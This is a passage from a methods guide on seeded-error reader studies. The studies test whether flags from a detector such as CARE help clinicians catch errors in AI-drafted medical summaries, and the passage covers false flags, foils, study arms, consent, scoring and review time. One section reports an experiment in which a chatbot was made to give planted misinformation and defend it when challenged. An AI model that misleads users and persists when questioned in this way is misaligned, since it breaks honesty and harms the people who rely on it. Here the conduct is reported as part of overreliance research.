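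When researchers compare two error rates and keep the flags' recall fixed, they can hold either precision or the false-flag rate constant, but not both. If they hold the false-flag rate constant, readers in the low-error group meet fewer errors and less reliable flags, and either could lower their detection rate. The team can equalize precision by removing false flags from the low-error summaries, but those readers then see far fewer flags. If the aim is to predict what will happen in a hospital whose tool makes few errors, it is better to leave the false flags in, because readers at that hospital would meet them too.

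The team can keep CARE's pattern of flags and still have serious errors in a quarter of the summaries by planting one error in each summary, all of them worth correcting but only one in four dangerous. Readers then see the usual 2.3 flags per summary, with 39% precision. This design suits a tool that makes about one error per summary, as Llama-3.3-70B, the older open-weight model behind these summaries, did. For a tool that makes far fewer errors, it would overstate how well the flags work.

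A real product might not keep the same recall at a lower error rate, either. CARE flags as few sentences as it can while keeping the share of summaries with an unflagged unsupported sentence to 15% or less. If 1.47% of sentences were unsupported and errors were independent, about 22% of 17-sentence summaries would contain at least one. A recalibrated detector could then stay within the 15% limit by catching the errors in only about a third of those summaries. That is the break-even recall from the first worked example, so a product could meet its safety target and still leave readers no better off than with no highlighting. Researchers should therefore recalibrate the detector on summaries from the tool they are testing and measure its recall again.

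Other choices change the pattern of flags just as much. When Bedi and colleagues replaced Llama with newer summarizers and recalibrated, CARE flagged between 37% and 62% of sentences, apparently because it rated more of them as only partly supported. Reviewing a clinic note with more than half of its lines in red is very different from reviewing one with two or three marks. The rating model matters too. A hospital that had to keep its data on its own computers could use AlignScore, an openly available consistency checker, which would flag 59% of sentences in hospital-course summaries. The small language model Qwen3.5-4B would flag all of them, so the highlighting would not help a reader choose which sentences to check.

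The position of the false flags deserves the same care as their number. In the tennis player's summary, all six flags fall in the last eight sentences, which cover the treatment plan, and a reader has to go back to the conversation to check the four false ones. If researchers placed four false flags at random, some might fall on "Sex: Male" or "Age: 58". Readers would dismiss those almost immediately, and the study would underestimate the time readers spend on false flags.

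Researchers can keep the detector's false flags in place, provided that clinicians confirm that the flagged sentences are correct. But if the detector also decides which planted errors to flag, the unflagged ones will probably be the harder ones, as with natural errors. Instead, the team can run the detector on the planted errors to measure its recall, then flag each error for a randomly chosen share of readers equal to that recall. If recall is much lower for one type of error, such as wrong reasons for a correct treatment, the share for that type can match its own recall. The results then show how readers respond to a realistic mix of flags, though not how they respond to the exact errors this detector misses.

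### Why perfect flags test the wrong product

A study that flags every planted error and nothing else can't measure d_u, because it has no unflagged errors. This design is easy to arrange and produces the most favorable results for the display, but it rewards readers for checking only the highlighted sentences, the habit that highlighting is most likely to encourage. A reader who did this would miss no planted errors and would finish sooner than one who checked the whole summary.

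The study needs false flags as well as unflagged errors. If every flag marked a real error, readers could work that out after a few summaries, then delete each flagged sentence without opening the source record and score 100% on flagged errors. With CARE's hospital-course pattern, the same strategy would remove three correct sentences for every two wrong ones. Readers might also trust the unmarked text more if the flags were never wrong, so the study could exaggerate both the benefit of highlighting and the loss of vigilance.

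In the programming experiment described earlier, near-perfect highlights raised editing of the marked code by 18 percentage points, while highlights that often marked correct code raised it by only 3. A hospital that relied on a study of near-perfect highlights to buy a detector that often flags correct text would probably see a smaller effect than the study reported.

The one legitimate use of an idealized display with perfect flags is to test the display design. If readers barely improve even with perfect flags, a better detector won't help, and the team can drop the design early. Detection rates from this test shouldn't appear in claims about any product.

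### Foils for readers who accept any flag

Suppose two readers each correct 90% of flagged errors. One checks every flag against the source record and wrongly changes 10% of the correct statements that are flagged. The other assumes every flag is right and changes 90% of these correct statements. In ten summaries with CARE's pattern, both would fix about eight errors, but the first would alter one or two correct statements and the second about 13. Only their responses to the false flags distinguish the two readers, so the false flags serve as foils, items that a careful reader should reject and an uncritical one will accept.

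Fox and colleagues had this problem when they asked clinicians to check the census. They gave a physician who co-wrote the paper 30 suspected errors, with the full note and transcript for each. Twenty-one were verified findings, and the other nine were foils, which the two reviewing AI models had rated important but did not verify. The page didn't show which were which. The physician accepted 20 of the 21 findings and all nine foils. An independent clinician then judged 12 other findings and four other foils, and accepted all 16.

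Because of the foils, the team acknowledges that it can't tell whether an acceptance rate of 45 out of 46 means that nearly all of the findings are real or that clinicians who are asked to check flags simply accept them. Without the foils, the rate would have passed as excellent support for the findings. In another sitting, the same physician reviewed ten omissions that the AI models had rejected as errors, abstained on two and endorsed the rejection of the other eight. So the physician agreed with nearly everything put forward as an error, and with every rejection they judged. The two sittings used different kinds of material, and both sets of answers may be right, but a reviewer who tends to agree would probably give the same answers.

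The foils could not show whether the checking was careless, because they were not known to be correct statements. The AI models' strict instructions led them to reject even real faults that were trivial or followed a documentation convention, so a clinician who called such an item a genuine error may well have been applying a reasonable standard. If other clinicians had confirmed all nine statements against the transcript, calling every one an error would have been strong evidence of careless checking. Even a reader with a 50% chance of wrongly calling each such foil an error would do so for all nine only about once in 500 attempts.

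A seeded-error study can do better because the researchers control both versions of a sentence. They can show some readers the correct echocardiogram line from the tennis player's summary ("low pumping function") and others an altered one ("normal pumping function"), with a flag on both. The wording, position and color are almost identical, so readers can tell the foil (the correct line with a flag) from the error only by checking the source record. If readers change both versions equally often, they are following the flag. If they change the altered line but leave the correct one alone, they have checked the record.

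Researchers should not tell readers how many flags are false, or add so many foils that the highlighting is less accurate than the product's. Going by CARE's figures, twenty hospital-course summaries already contain about 28 false flags, so there is little need to add more. Once clinicians have confirmed that the marked sentences are correct, each can serve as a foil.

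## Study arms, instructions and participant workload

In the core comparison, different readers see the same planted error in one of three states: flagged, unflagged in a summary that has other flags, or in a summary with no highlighting. For example, the shares of readers who correct the altered echocardiogram line in the tennis player's summary, "normal pumping function", in the three states estimate d_f, d_u and d_0, respectively. The wording and the source record are the same each time, so the three rates can't differ because some errors are easier to spot than others.

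### A rotation of readers and summaries

A reader who sees the same summary in all three states may remember the error from the first reading. Researchers can avoid this by dividing the summaries into three sets, randomly assigning readers to three groups, and rotating the states across the groups so that each reader sees each summary only once.

| | Set 1 | Set 2 | Set 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | Error flagged | Error unflagged, other flags shown | No highlighting |
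| Group B | Error unflagged, other flags shown | No highlighting | Error flagged |
| Group C | No highlighting | Error flagged | Error unflagged, other flags shown |

Suppose a study has 30 readers and 12 summaries, split into three sets of four, with one planted error in each summary. Each reader reads all 12 summaries once. Ten readers see each error in each state, so the study collects 120 error readings per state. The false flags are in the same places in both highlighted versions of a summary, so the versions differ only in whether the planted error is flagged.

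With equal thirds, half the errors in the highlighted summaries carry no flag, so readers experience a flag recall of 50%, compared with 85.7% for CARE on hospital-course summaries. Readers who notice how many errors are unflagged may stop relying on the flags, and the study would then understate how much a better detector reduces vigilance. To match CARE's recall, the team would flag six of every seven errors in highlighted summaries. Each reader would then see about one unflagged error in those summaries instead of four, so the team would need 3.5 times as many readers to collect the same number of readings of such errors. A team that can't recruit that many readers can keep equal thirds and report the recall its readers experienced.

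Flagged and unflagged errors belong in one mixed block, because readers would notice if every error was flagged in four summaries and none in the next four. Summaries without highlighting belong in a separate block, with a notice that the highlighting is off. Otherwise, readers may think an unmarked page means the software found nothing wrong. Half of each group starts with the highlighted block and half with the unhighlighted one.

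### Why one state has no highlighting

The translation experiment by Sarti and colleagues shows how misleading results can be without a baseline. Their best highlights marked text that earlier translators had agreed on changing. Translators who saw these highlights edited 26% of the highlighted text and about 6% of the rest when working into Dutch, and 37% and about 8% when working into Italian. From these figures alone, the highlights seem to have drawn attention to the right places in both languages.

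The researchers then applied the same highlights to the work of translators who had seen no highlights. The figures below for unmarked text are calculated from the ratios the researchers report.

| Share of text edited | Highlights shown | No highlights shown |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch, text that the highlights cover | 26% | 28% |
| Dutch, remaining text | 6% | 11% |
| Italian, text that the highlights cover | 37% | 18% |
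| Italian, remaining text | 8% | 3% |

The Dutch translators with highlights edited the marked text no more than those without highlights, and edited the unmarked text about half as much. The Italian translators with highlights edited both marked and unmarked text more than those without. These figures are weak evidence about the effect of highlighting, because edits are not the same as errors caught and only three translators per language worked without highlights. But they show that a study without a no-highlight group would have reported the same encouraging pattern for both languages.

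The no-highlight condition was also needed to measure the effect of highlights on the correction of planted errors. Translators with highlights corrected 16% to 20% more of the 13 critical errors than those without. Yet most translators said afterwards that the highlights had not influenced their editing or helped them find errors they would otherwise have missed, so asking readers whether the flags helped cannot replace a control condition. The experiment provides little evidence about unflagged errors, because one set of highlights covered all 13 errors and the others covered more than 62%.

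### When to add other arms

If a study finds that flags improve review, randomly placed flags can help explain why. Flags may help because they mark the right sentences, or because any mark reminds readers that the draft contains mistakes. If readers do just as well with the same number of flags placed at random, the detector's accuracy doesn't explain the benefit. Sarti and colleagues used random highlights only in a calculation and never showed them to translators. If random flags were as frequent as CARE's in hospital-course summaries, they would cover about one planted error in seven. Readers would probably soon notice how poor these flags were and might then distrust the real ones, so this arm needs its own readers.

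Graded highlighting, with stronger and weaker marks, is worth testing if the product will use it. Readers may neglect weakly flagged errors, much as physicians accepted risky translations that carried the middle quality label. Sarti and colleagues used two grades, for minor and major errors. Each extra grade adds a state to test and a column to the rotation, which leaves fewer readings per state, so a first study should probably use ungraded flags.

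Warning readers that flags miss some errors makes sense once a pilot or earlier study has found d_u below d_0. The nudge tested by Qazi and colleagues included a similar warning. According to their registry entry, it combined the accuracy statement with a standard safety warning that stayed on screen even when the traffic light was green. To isolate the effect of a warning, a team can give some readers highlighting, some a warning, some both and some neither. The warning-only group is needed because the sentence "AI summaries contain errors" could make people read more carefully even without highlighting. Each reader should be in only one group, because those who have seen the warning will remember it.

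### One state per reader or all three

In the rotation, each reader serves as their own comparison, which makes the results more precise because readers differ so much. Without flags, the share of omissions that CARE's three clinicians highlighted ranged from 20% to 70%, with a standard deviation of about 27 percentage points. If clinicians in general vary that much, two groups of ten working under identical conditions would often differ by 10 points or more by chance. Three people give a poor estimate of the spread, but even half that spread would be a problem for a small study that gave each group only one state.

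Sarti and colleagues gave each translator one type of highlight. They tried to balance the groups by sorting translators into fast, average and slow after a warm-up task, then drawing from each category for every type of highlight. This balanced speed but perhaps not willingness to change a text. Without highlights, the translators into Italian edited 5% of the text and those into Dutch 14%. Sarti and colleagues suggest that cultural factors may explain why the two groups of translators responded so differently to highlights, and they found the difference consistently across individuals. But each baseline comes from three translators, so personal habits could explain much of the difference.

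Comparing readers with themselves risks carry-over from one condition to the next. In *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases*, 42 physicians diagnosed 40 cases and then, on the same day, diagnosed the same 40 with a language model's help. Any improvement may partly come from seeing the cases a second time. The researchers barred the physicians from consulting references between rounds but could not keep them from thinking about the cases.

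The rotation never repeats a summary, so readers can't reuse an answer, but they can still become suspicious. A reader who finds one unflagged error learns that the flags are incomplete, and may guess that somebody planted it and start checking every line. Several translators reported that errors the highlights missed led them to disregard the highlights and check each sentence. This suspicion raises d_u as the session goes on, and also raises d_0 if the block without highlighting comes later. Readers who have grown used to flags could instead read unhighlighted text carelessly.

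Having half the readers start with the highlighted block and half with the unhighlighted one lets the team measure carry-over. If readers who start with the unhighlighted block catch 50% of its errors, and those who reach it second catch 60%, the highlighted summaries have probably changed how the second group reads. The team can then analyse only each reader's first block, which amounts to a between-reader study with half the data. A between-reader study is better from the outset for studying how trust builds up over dozens of summaries, because switching the highlighting on or off would interrupt the habit readers are forming.

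### A record that readers can search

Readers can correct "normal pumping function" only if they can find the echocardiogram report. They need the whole source record, with a search box and the usual division into notes, results and medications. If finding the report takes five minutes, a careful reader may give up, and researchers will attribute the missed error to inattention when the cause was poor record-viewing software.

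Links from the summary to the record may make checking quicker. *Sentence-Level Provenance for AI Medical Record Summarization in a Click-to-Inspect Interface* (Parambath, Pulpo and Hartman, 2026) describes an interface in which clicking any summary sentence opens the original note beside the summary, scrolls to the most similar sentence and highlights it. In 30-minute video sessions, 46 clinicians tried it on two invented patient charts and gave it an average usability score of 86 out of 100. They liked being able to check the statements that mattered without losing their place. The study did not measure whether they caught more errors or checked faster. All three authors hold equity in the company that developed the interface.

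In a seeded-error study, links like these would make some planted errors much easier to catch than others. A click on "severe aortic stenosis" would probably take the reader to the cardiologist's "moderate aortic stenosis", because the two sentences are nearly identical. An invented follow-up appointment has no source sentence, but the software still links it to whichever sentence is most similar. A wrong reason for a treatment may take several passages to refute, and the interface shows only one. The software also classes a match as verified if its similarity score is at least 0.70, which two sentences that differ by one crucial word could easily reach. Researchers should therefore click on every planted error before the study starts. Any links should be available in all three states, so that their effect can be separated from that of the flags.

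Showing people the evidence may also make them too quick to agree. In *HoT* (2025), people judged whether AI answers to arithmetic and reading questions were right. Highlighting the facts that supported each answer cut their time by nearly 25%, to 47 seconds, and raised their accuracy on correct answers from 79% to 84%. On wrong answers, their accuracy fell to 55%. The results varied widely, so the changes in accuracy may be due to chance. Still, the possibility that people agree too quickly is a reason to keep links to evidence out of the study if the product doesn't have them.

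The most realistic test environment is a copy of the hospital's own record software, like the one trainees used in the Oregon simulations. A cheaper option is a sandbox, a test system with no connection to live care. *A Secure User Interface for Preclinical Evaluation of AI* (Gleason, Kidu and colleagues, 2026) describes one built at Johns Hopkins University for AI tools that sort and answer patients' messages, and loaded with 6,941 real messages. Clinicians and others who tried it asked for more information about the patients to judge the AI's output. The software that removed identifying details also masked some medication names, which would be a serious problem in a study with planted drug errors. It missed about 5% of the identifying details, so the team kept treating the messages as confidential.

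Sarti and colleagues built a bare two-column editor without spellchecking or glossaries, so that nobody gained from knowing a particular tool. A plain viewer is similarly fair to readers from different hospitals. If all the readers work at one hospital, a copy of that hospital's system is better because they already know where to look.

### What to tell readers

The instructions affect what the detection rate measures. Readers told to "find the errors" know that errors exist and will keep looking, so their rate measures how well they can search. Readers told to "edit this summary as you would before signing it" must decide how much checking it deserves, as they do at work. Their rate will probably be lower, but it is more relevant to a hospital considering flags. The clinicians who tested CARE did something in between, since they marked missing content in the record before editing.

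A team can use both instructions if the search task comes last, because that task reveals the purpose of the study. After readers have signed all their summaries, they can recheck two or three and mark anything wrong. A reader who missed the echocardiogram error while editing but finds it now was able to catch it and hadn't checked closely enough. A reader who misses it twice may need a better record viewer or more knowledge of cardiology.

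All readers should get the same instructions, apart from a sentence or two explaining what a flag means. That explanation should match the product's, because telling readers that "flags catch 86% of errors" would itself be an intervention. The mammography experiment described in *Augmentation or erosion* opened with correct suggestions to build trust, and a practice summary with perfect flags could do the same by accident. The practice summary should therefore include a false flag and an unflagged error at roughly the product's usual rates, with no feedback on either.

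Parambath and colleagues asked clinicians to think aloud, and moderators asked them why they checked particular statements. Both methods are useful in a pilot, but in the main study the moderators' questions would remind readers to check.

### Concealment, consent and debriefing

If readers know that each summary contains one planted error, they will look until they find it and then stop. Researchers therefore usually need to conceal how many errors there are and where they are, and preferably also that they were planted. A consent form can do this without saying anything false by explaining that the study examines how clinicians review AI-drafted summaries, that the drafts may contain mistakes, and that the researchers are withholding some details until the end. An ethics committee should approve this wording. The risk to patients is negligible, because the summaries describe invented or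 de-identified people and nobody will use them for treatment.

The instructions about the flags need equally careful wording. Researchers decide which planted errors are flagged in the rotation, so telling participants that software chose every flag would be false. The instructions can say "The highlighting shows statements that may be wrong," which is accurate and reveals nothing about the design.

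Participants who look up a study's public registration may learn about deliberate errors that the team meant to conceal. The registry entry for the trial by Qazi and colleagues states that three of the six recommendations contain deliberate errors, and its title includes the words "automation bias". The AEA RCT Registry entry for the earlier Lahore trial hides some information from the public, but its visible text also mentions the deliberate errors. A team can keep the registered title neutral and, where the registry allows it, hide the description of the errors until the last reader has finished.

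After the last session, the team should first ask readers whether they suspected planted errors, and from which summary. It should then show them every planted error with its correct version, explain which flags were false, and let them withdraw their data. Employers should never see individual results, since a list of the dangerous errors a named doctor missed could harm that doctor's career. Debriefing after the first of two sessions would spoil the second, as the improvement among the returning Oregon trainees suggests. Readers from the same department should agree not to discuss the summaries until everyone has finished.

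### A session budget

Bedi and colleagues recorded an average time of 11.4 minutes for reviews without flags. At that pace, 12 summaries take 2 hours 17 minutes. The other times in this budget are estimates.

| Activity | Minutes |
|---|---|
| Consent and instructions | 10 |
| Practice summary | 11 |
| 12 summaries | 137 |
| Two breaks | 20 |
| Questionnaire and debriefing | 15 |
| Total | 193 |

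More than three hours is a lot to ask of readers after a clinic. With two sessions of six summaries, each session takes about 68 minutes of reading, close to the 75 minutes that physicians had for six cases in the Lahore trials. But some readers won't come back for the second session, and the rest will have had time to talk to each other.

The pace depends heavily on the task. *For the record*, a review of AI tools that draft clinical notes, reports that clinicians in simulations took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit a draft, so 12 summaries would take 54 minutes. The clinicians who tested CARE also read the whole source and marked omissions in it, which took about 8.4 seconds per source sentence. The long hospital records in CARE's test data average 358 sentences, so at that rate one record would take 50 minutes and 12 would take ten hours. A pilot with the actual records and instructions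 is the only safe basis for estimating how much time participants will need.

Tired readers probably miss more, so each state should appear equally often early and late in the session. Breaks should fall between summaries, with the clock stopped. Readers will also take unplanned pauses. Sarti and colleagues excluded gaps of more than five minutes between logged actions from their editing times.

The order in which readers see good and bad output may matter less than expected. *Should artificial intelligence be used in conjunction with Neuroimaging* describes an experiment in which the order of correct and incorrect diagnostic suggestions had no effect on whether physicians accepted later ones. This finding may not apply to uncertainty flags, so randomizing the order of summaries within each block is still worthwhile, and it takes no extra effort.

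A time limit on each summary stops slow readers before they reach the last lines, as happened to many of the programmers with ten minutes per task. With no limit, readers may check every line, and the study would then not show the harm false flags do. A limit on the whole session is a reasonable compromise because readers can decide how to divide their time and use any minutes the flags save to check unmarked text.

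Interruptions make a session more like work on a ward but also make the results more variable. In the simulated ward round in *Exploring the Potential of Ambient AI for Inpatient Documentation*, pagers went off and the background noise grew so loud that one junior doctor couldn't think. A study of flags could add scripted phone calls at the same points in every reader's session, spread evenly over the three states. The calls are probably best left to a second study, after one without interruptions has shown that the flags have some effect.

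### Recruitment and pay

Parambath and colleagues paid participants US$25 for half an hour. At the same rate, the session budgeted above would cost about $160 per reader. A flat fee is best, because paying per summary rewards speed and paying per error found encourages readers to hunt for errors instead of reviewing as they normally would. Of the 107 clinicians who expressed interest in the Parambath study, 46 (43%) completed a session. A team that needs 30 readers should therefore expect to need at least 70 interested clinicians, and probably more for a session six times as long.

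Readers should be people who sign this kind of summary at work. Parambath and colleagues recruited across specialties, from internal medicine and surgery to dermatology and psychiatry, which is fine for testing whether an interface is pleasant to use. A mixed group causes problems when errors are planted, because a cardiologist may immediately see that an echocardiogram finding doesn't fit, while a dermatologist may not. For discharge summaries, the natural readers are hospital physicians and the residents who write most of the drafts. No reader should also be an author of the study, which was the case for all three readers in CARE.

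Seniority may matter even more than specialty. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* tested 20 radiology residents at two levels of training and found that more training strongly protected against automation bias, with an odds ratio of 0.09. With so few residents, the true effect could be much smaller, and the paper recommends confirming it in a larger group. Still, if most of the senior readers landed in one rotation group, the errors flagged for that group would seem easier to catch with a flag than they are. Researchers can prevent this by randomly assigning readers to the three groups within each level of seniority.

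## Measuring detection, review time and trust

Each reader's session produces edited summaries, a log of clicks and keystrokes, and questionnaire answers. The same session can give very different detection rates depending on which of these records researchers score, so they should set the scoring rules before the first reader starts.

### Four ways to score a catch

The weakest outcome is that the reader looked at the passage. A log can record that a sentence was on the screen, and an eye tracker can record that the reader's gaze rested on it, but neither measures whether the reader doubted it. Marking the sentence as wrong is better evidence. A correction goes further by replacing the false statement with what the source record supports. The strictest outcome is a signed summary in which the false statement appears nowhere and the reader has not put a new mistake in its place.

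The two strictest outcomes can differ because summaries repeat information. The tennis player's summary gives his dose of Lasix, a drug that removes excess fluid, in three places. If researchers change all three from 80 mg to 40 mg, a reader who corrects only one has found the error, but the next doctor may still copy the wrong dose.

Suppose one reader reviews six highlighted summaries with one planted error in each.

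| Planted error | Flag | What the reader does | Looked | Marked | Corrected | Signed free of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tylenol every 4 hours instead of 6 | Yes | Opens the clinician's instruction and changes the interval | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Invented rheumatology follow-up | Yes | Searches the record and deletes the line | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Lasix 40 mg instead of 80 mg, in three places | Yes | Corrects the first mention only | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
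| "Severe" aortic stenosis instead of "moderate" | No | Marks the word, can't find the cardiology note, signs anyway | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Wrong reason for a metformin increase | No | Reads the sentence and leaves it | Yes | No | No | No |
| Finished chemotherapy listed as upcoming | No | Never scrolls down to it | No | No | No | No |
| Total | | | 5 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 2 of 6 |

The detection rate is 83%, 67%, 50% or 33%, depending on the rule for what counts as a detection. The rule also changes the most important comparison, between flagged and unflagged errors. If looking at an error is enough, the reader detects all three flagged errors and two of the three unflagged ones, but if the reader must correct the error, the unflagged count falls to zero.

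The signed text is the best main outcome because it is what reaches the next clinician. The weaker outcomes are still worth recording because they show at which step a reader failed to correct an error. For example, the reader who marked "severe" but couldn't find the cardiology note needed a better record viewer, and a flag would not have helped much.

Deletions need a separate scoring rule, because deleting an invented appointment corrects the error, but deleting the Lasix lines replaces a wrong dose with a missing one. Someone who doesn't know which errors were flagged should compare each signed summary with the answer key. Counting changed characters can't replace this comparison, because a small edit can fully correct an error. Sarti and colleagues give the example of an Italian translator who changes the masculine word for "translator" to the feminine, which completes the correction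 but changes only about 30% of the word's characters.

Reading edited summaries can also reveal errors that the editors missed. In *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*, physicians had ten minutes to review the record and three to edit a summary. Evaluators still perceived more invented content in the edited AI summaries, though it was not typically severe. The paper notes that physicians may have missed more errors because of the time limits, and that evaluators may have recognized the AI's style. Planting errors makes the results depend less on evaluators' impressions, because an answer key lists the errors to look for.

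### Why a displayed flag is not a detection

A study can make highlighting look effective by crediting the reader with every error the software flags, as CARE's coverage endpoint did for omissions. Under that rule, the earlier formula for the share of errors caught becomes

r + (1 − r) × d_u

The score no longer depends on d_f, the detection rate on flagged errors, so it is the same whether or not readers respond to the flags. CARE's recall on hospital-course summaries is 85.7%, so a reader who signed every summary without reading it would score 86%.

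The rule overstates the true result by r × (1 − d_f). The overstatement is about 9 percentage points if readers correct 90% of flagged errors and 51 points if they correct only 40%, so it is largest for the display that readers ignore most. The rule does not inflate the result for the group without highlighting.

Researchers also need to know how readers responded to each flag. Bedi and colleagues did not log whether clinicians accepted or rejected individual flags, so they had to rely on edits and highlights. The translation editor built by Sarti and colleagues recorded when a translator removed highlights. This is more informative but still ambiguous, because someone may remove a highlight after checking the word or because the color is distracting. Asking readers to accept or dismiss every flag would resolve the ambiguity, but it would also force them to attend to each one, so a study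 should do this only if the product does.

A detection rate based on readers' marks means little without the number of wrong marks, because a reader who marks everything finds every error. The clinicians who tested CARE highlighted about 33 source sentences per review as important and missing, and GPT-5 labeled roughly five of those as true omissions.

### Harm done by review

Readers can also introduce errors into a correct summary. Researchers should count the correct statements whose meaning readers change, separately for flagged and unflagged text, and have a clinician rate the potential harm of each change.

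*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* shows why a study must count both missed errors and accepted false alerts. In a simulated system, 120 senior medical students prescribed drugs for nine scenarios with correct alerts, incorrect alerts or none. Compared with no alerts, correct alerts reduced missed prescribing errors by 38% to 47%, depending on task complexity and interruptions, while incorrect alerts increased them by 25% to 33%. The students also accepted false alerts at rates of 52% to 66%. An evaluation that used only correct alerts would have found the large benefit but missed these harms.

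Wrong AI advice also sways qualified professionals, though apparently less. In *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists’ Reaction Time and Decision-Making*, Lester, Rowell and colleagues (2025) asked 30 pharmacists to compare photographs of filled prescription bottles with reference images. Each pharmacist checked 100 bottles with AI help and 100 without. The AI showed half of them yes-or-no matches on features such as color and shape, and showed the others a chart of its predicted probabilities as well. Without help, pharmacists accepted 94.6% of correctly filled bottles. When the AI wrongly advised rejecting a correct bottle, those who saw the probabilities accepted 86.2% and the others accepted 81.2%. An unnecessary rejection in a pharmacy usually leads to a second check, but a clinician who changes a correct dose may harm the patient.

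A reader may also follow a flag without opening the source record, and the final text won't always show this. If a flag marks "normal pumping function", a reader can guess that the answer is "low" and get full credit. The log should record whether the reader opened the passage that refutes the statement at any point before changing it. A correct change made without opening that passage may reflect medical knowledge, as with the Tylenol schedule, or a guess. The reader's response to false flags helps show which.

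### Review time

Total time, from opening a summary to signing it, is the easiest measure and the one hospitals care about. It depends on the length of the material, so a study should also report time per sentence. In the CARE study, hospital records were longer than clinic visits, and random assignment put 21 hospital stays among the 37 reviews with flags and 24 among the 38 without. Clinicians took 7.95 seconds per source sentence with flags and 8.40 without. The intervals overlap almost completely, so adjusting for length doesn't change the conclusion, but it could if hospital stays were split less evenly.

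Total time can also hide a difference between tasks. In *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation* (Takayama, Sado and colleagues, 2026), 17 eye doctors produced a discharge summary and then a referral for each of six simulated patients. Eight edited AI drafts and nine wrote from scratch. Editing took about 59 seconds less for the summaries and 53 seconds more for the referrals. Neither difference was statistically significant, and the two nearly cancel in the total. The AI's unedited drafts took the least time and got the lowest quality ratings from specialists who didn't know how each document had been produced.

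Researchers need to measure the time readers spend on flagged sentences separately from the time they spend on the rest of the summary. Software can estimate this roughly from the cursor position, and an eye tracker can measure it more accurately. Time in the source record should count towards the sentence that prompted the reader to look there, though identifying that sentence often takes judgment. The log should also record which notes the reader opened and what they searched for. If a reader searches for "echo" just after reaching "severe aortic stenosis", that is good evidence that they suspected an error, even if they didn't correct it.

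Time logs can't show whether faster review is better review, even when they separate flagged sentences from the rest. Suppose highlighting cuts the average review from ten minutes to seven at two hospitals, with readers at both now spending three minutes on flagged sentences and four on the rest. At one hospital, d_u, the detection rate for errors in unflagged sentences, stays at 50%, the same as without highlighting. At the other, it falls to 30%. The time logs are identical, but only the readers at the first hospital saved time by dropping checks they didn't need.

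Combining speed and detection into one score, such as errors caught per hour, makes this worse. With CARE's hospital-course pattern, a reader who checked only the flags might spend three minutes on each summary and catch an average of 0.9 errors in it, or 18 an hour. A reader who spent 11 minutes checking everything and caught the single error in each summary would catch five or six an hour. The first reader would score about three times higher despite skipping all the unflagged text. It is better to report time and detection side by side.

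Fast readers aren't necessarily careless, either. Sarti and colleagues found no clear relationship between translators' speed and how much their editing improved the text. In *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models*, a pilot of summaries with links to the source notes, physicians who relied on the summaries often finished their chart review sooner without losing accuracy.

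### When review seems to save no time

In *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) argue that readers who feel obliged to verify every line may gain nothing from better drafts. They base this on a pilot in which three physicians reviewed 24 AI-drafted reports for patients with chronic diseases. Each section appeared beside charts of the patient's data so that the physician could check it immediately. The physicians changed about 8% of the content on average and raised one minor safety concern. They rated the time and effort saved at 4.79 on a ten-point scale, where 5 represented writing the report by hand.

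Zhang and colleagues conclude that review took as long as writing because physicians are liable for what they approve and so must check all of it, however accurate the draft is. They call this an accountability paradox. If they are right, flags will save little time until clinicians feel they can check some statements less closely than others.

The pilot is weak evidence for that, though, because nobody timed the reviews. The 4.79 reflects opinions about time, and the three physicians' average ratings ranged from 4.00 to 5.38. Such opinions can be far off. Users of MedAgentBrief, the discharge-summary tool in the Stanford University pilot, thought it saved them more than ten minutes per summary, but the logs showed a saving of at most three. The reports also contained no planted errors, and the published results don't show how many statements each physician checked. Physicians who skimmed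 the drafts and found the job about as tiresome as usual could have given the same ratings. Timing the reviews, logging when physicians opened the records and planting a few errors would have distinguished between the two explanations.

### What interaction logs reveal

Logs can show some of what happens between opening a draft and accepting it. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) recorded the scrolling, clicks, typing, copying and pauses of 77 people recruited from two universities. The participants worked with a chatbot that gave them planted misinformation and defended it when challenged. In one task, they had 15 minutes to summarize a 700-word science article, and the chatbot's version contained 11 errors. For example, the article described sneezing as a way to flush out particulates, but the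 chatbot wrote "cells" instead of "particulates". The researchers scored each participant by the share of errors that remained in the submitted summary.

The researchers then divided the logs into windows of 10 to 60 seconds, used software to group similar windows, and looked for groups in which people kept unusually many or few errors. In the summary task, people who kept many errors tended to scroll quickly to a prominent part of the page and copy or paste a long block. Those who kept few were more likely to read the article at the start and make small, precise edits later. In a trip-planning task, heavy users of the chatbot's text copied and pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs, while the more careful group did so one to three times a minute.

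In a quiz about which items would help someone survive on the moon or in a desert, some people paused for a long time, typed a skeptical question such as "But there is no air on the moon?", and then accepted the chatbot's wrong answer. One said the chatbot had "convinced me". In a reader study, therefore, neither a long pause over a planted error nor a query about it can count as a detection.

These patterns are correlations, and the paper acknowledges that time pressure, low motivation or lack of knowledge could also produce them. Each window also gets the participant's score for the whole task, so the analysis can't show which action led someone to miss a particular error. The score is also weaker in the summary task because participants could remove the error about sneezing without noticing it, by leaving out the sentence. The participants, whose average age was 22, were not responsible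 for a patient.

Researchers know where each error is in a seeded-error study, so they can use the logs to compare what the same reader did on reaching a flagged error, an unflagged error and a correct statement of similar length. With highlighting on, readers might open the record for 60% of flagged statements but only 5% of unflagged ones. If they open it for 20% of the same unflagged statements with highlighting off, the flags have probably made them less likely to check those statements, whether or not they missed the seeded errors.

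### Trust and well-placed reliance

Questionnaires measure what readers think of a system. A widely used one, published by Jian, Bisantz and Drury in 2000, asks people to rate 12 statements from 1 to 7. Some statements concern confidence in the system and its reliability, and others concern suspicion and possible harm. Körber's later Trust in Automation questionnaire also asks about a person's general readiness to trust machines, which helps researchers judge whether a high trust rating reflects the system or the person.

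Such scales refer to "the system", but one system writes a highlighted summary and another flags parts of it. A reader may think the first is sloppy and the second excellent. Researchers should ask about each system and about the unmarked text. They can also ask for an estimate that they can check, such as how many of 100 unflagged sentences the reader believes are wrong. With CARE's hospital-course pattern, the correct answer is about one. In an enriched study, researchers can calculate the correct answer for that study from the summaries they showed.

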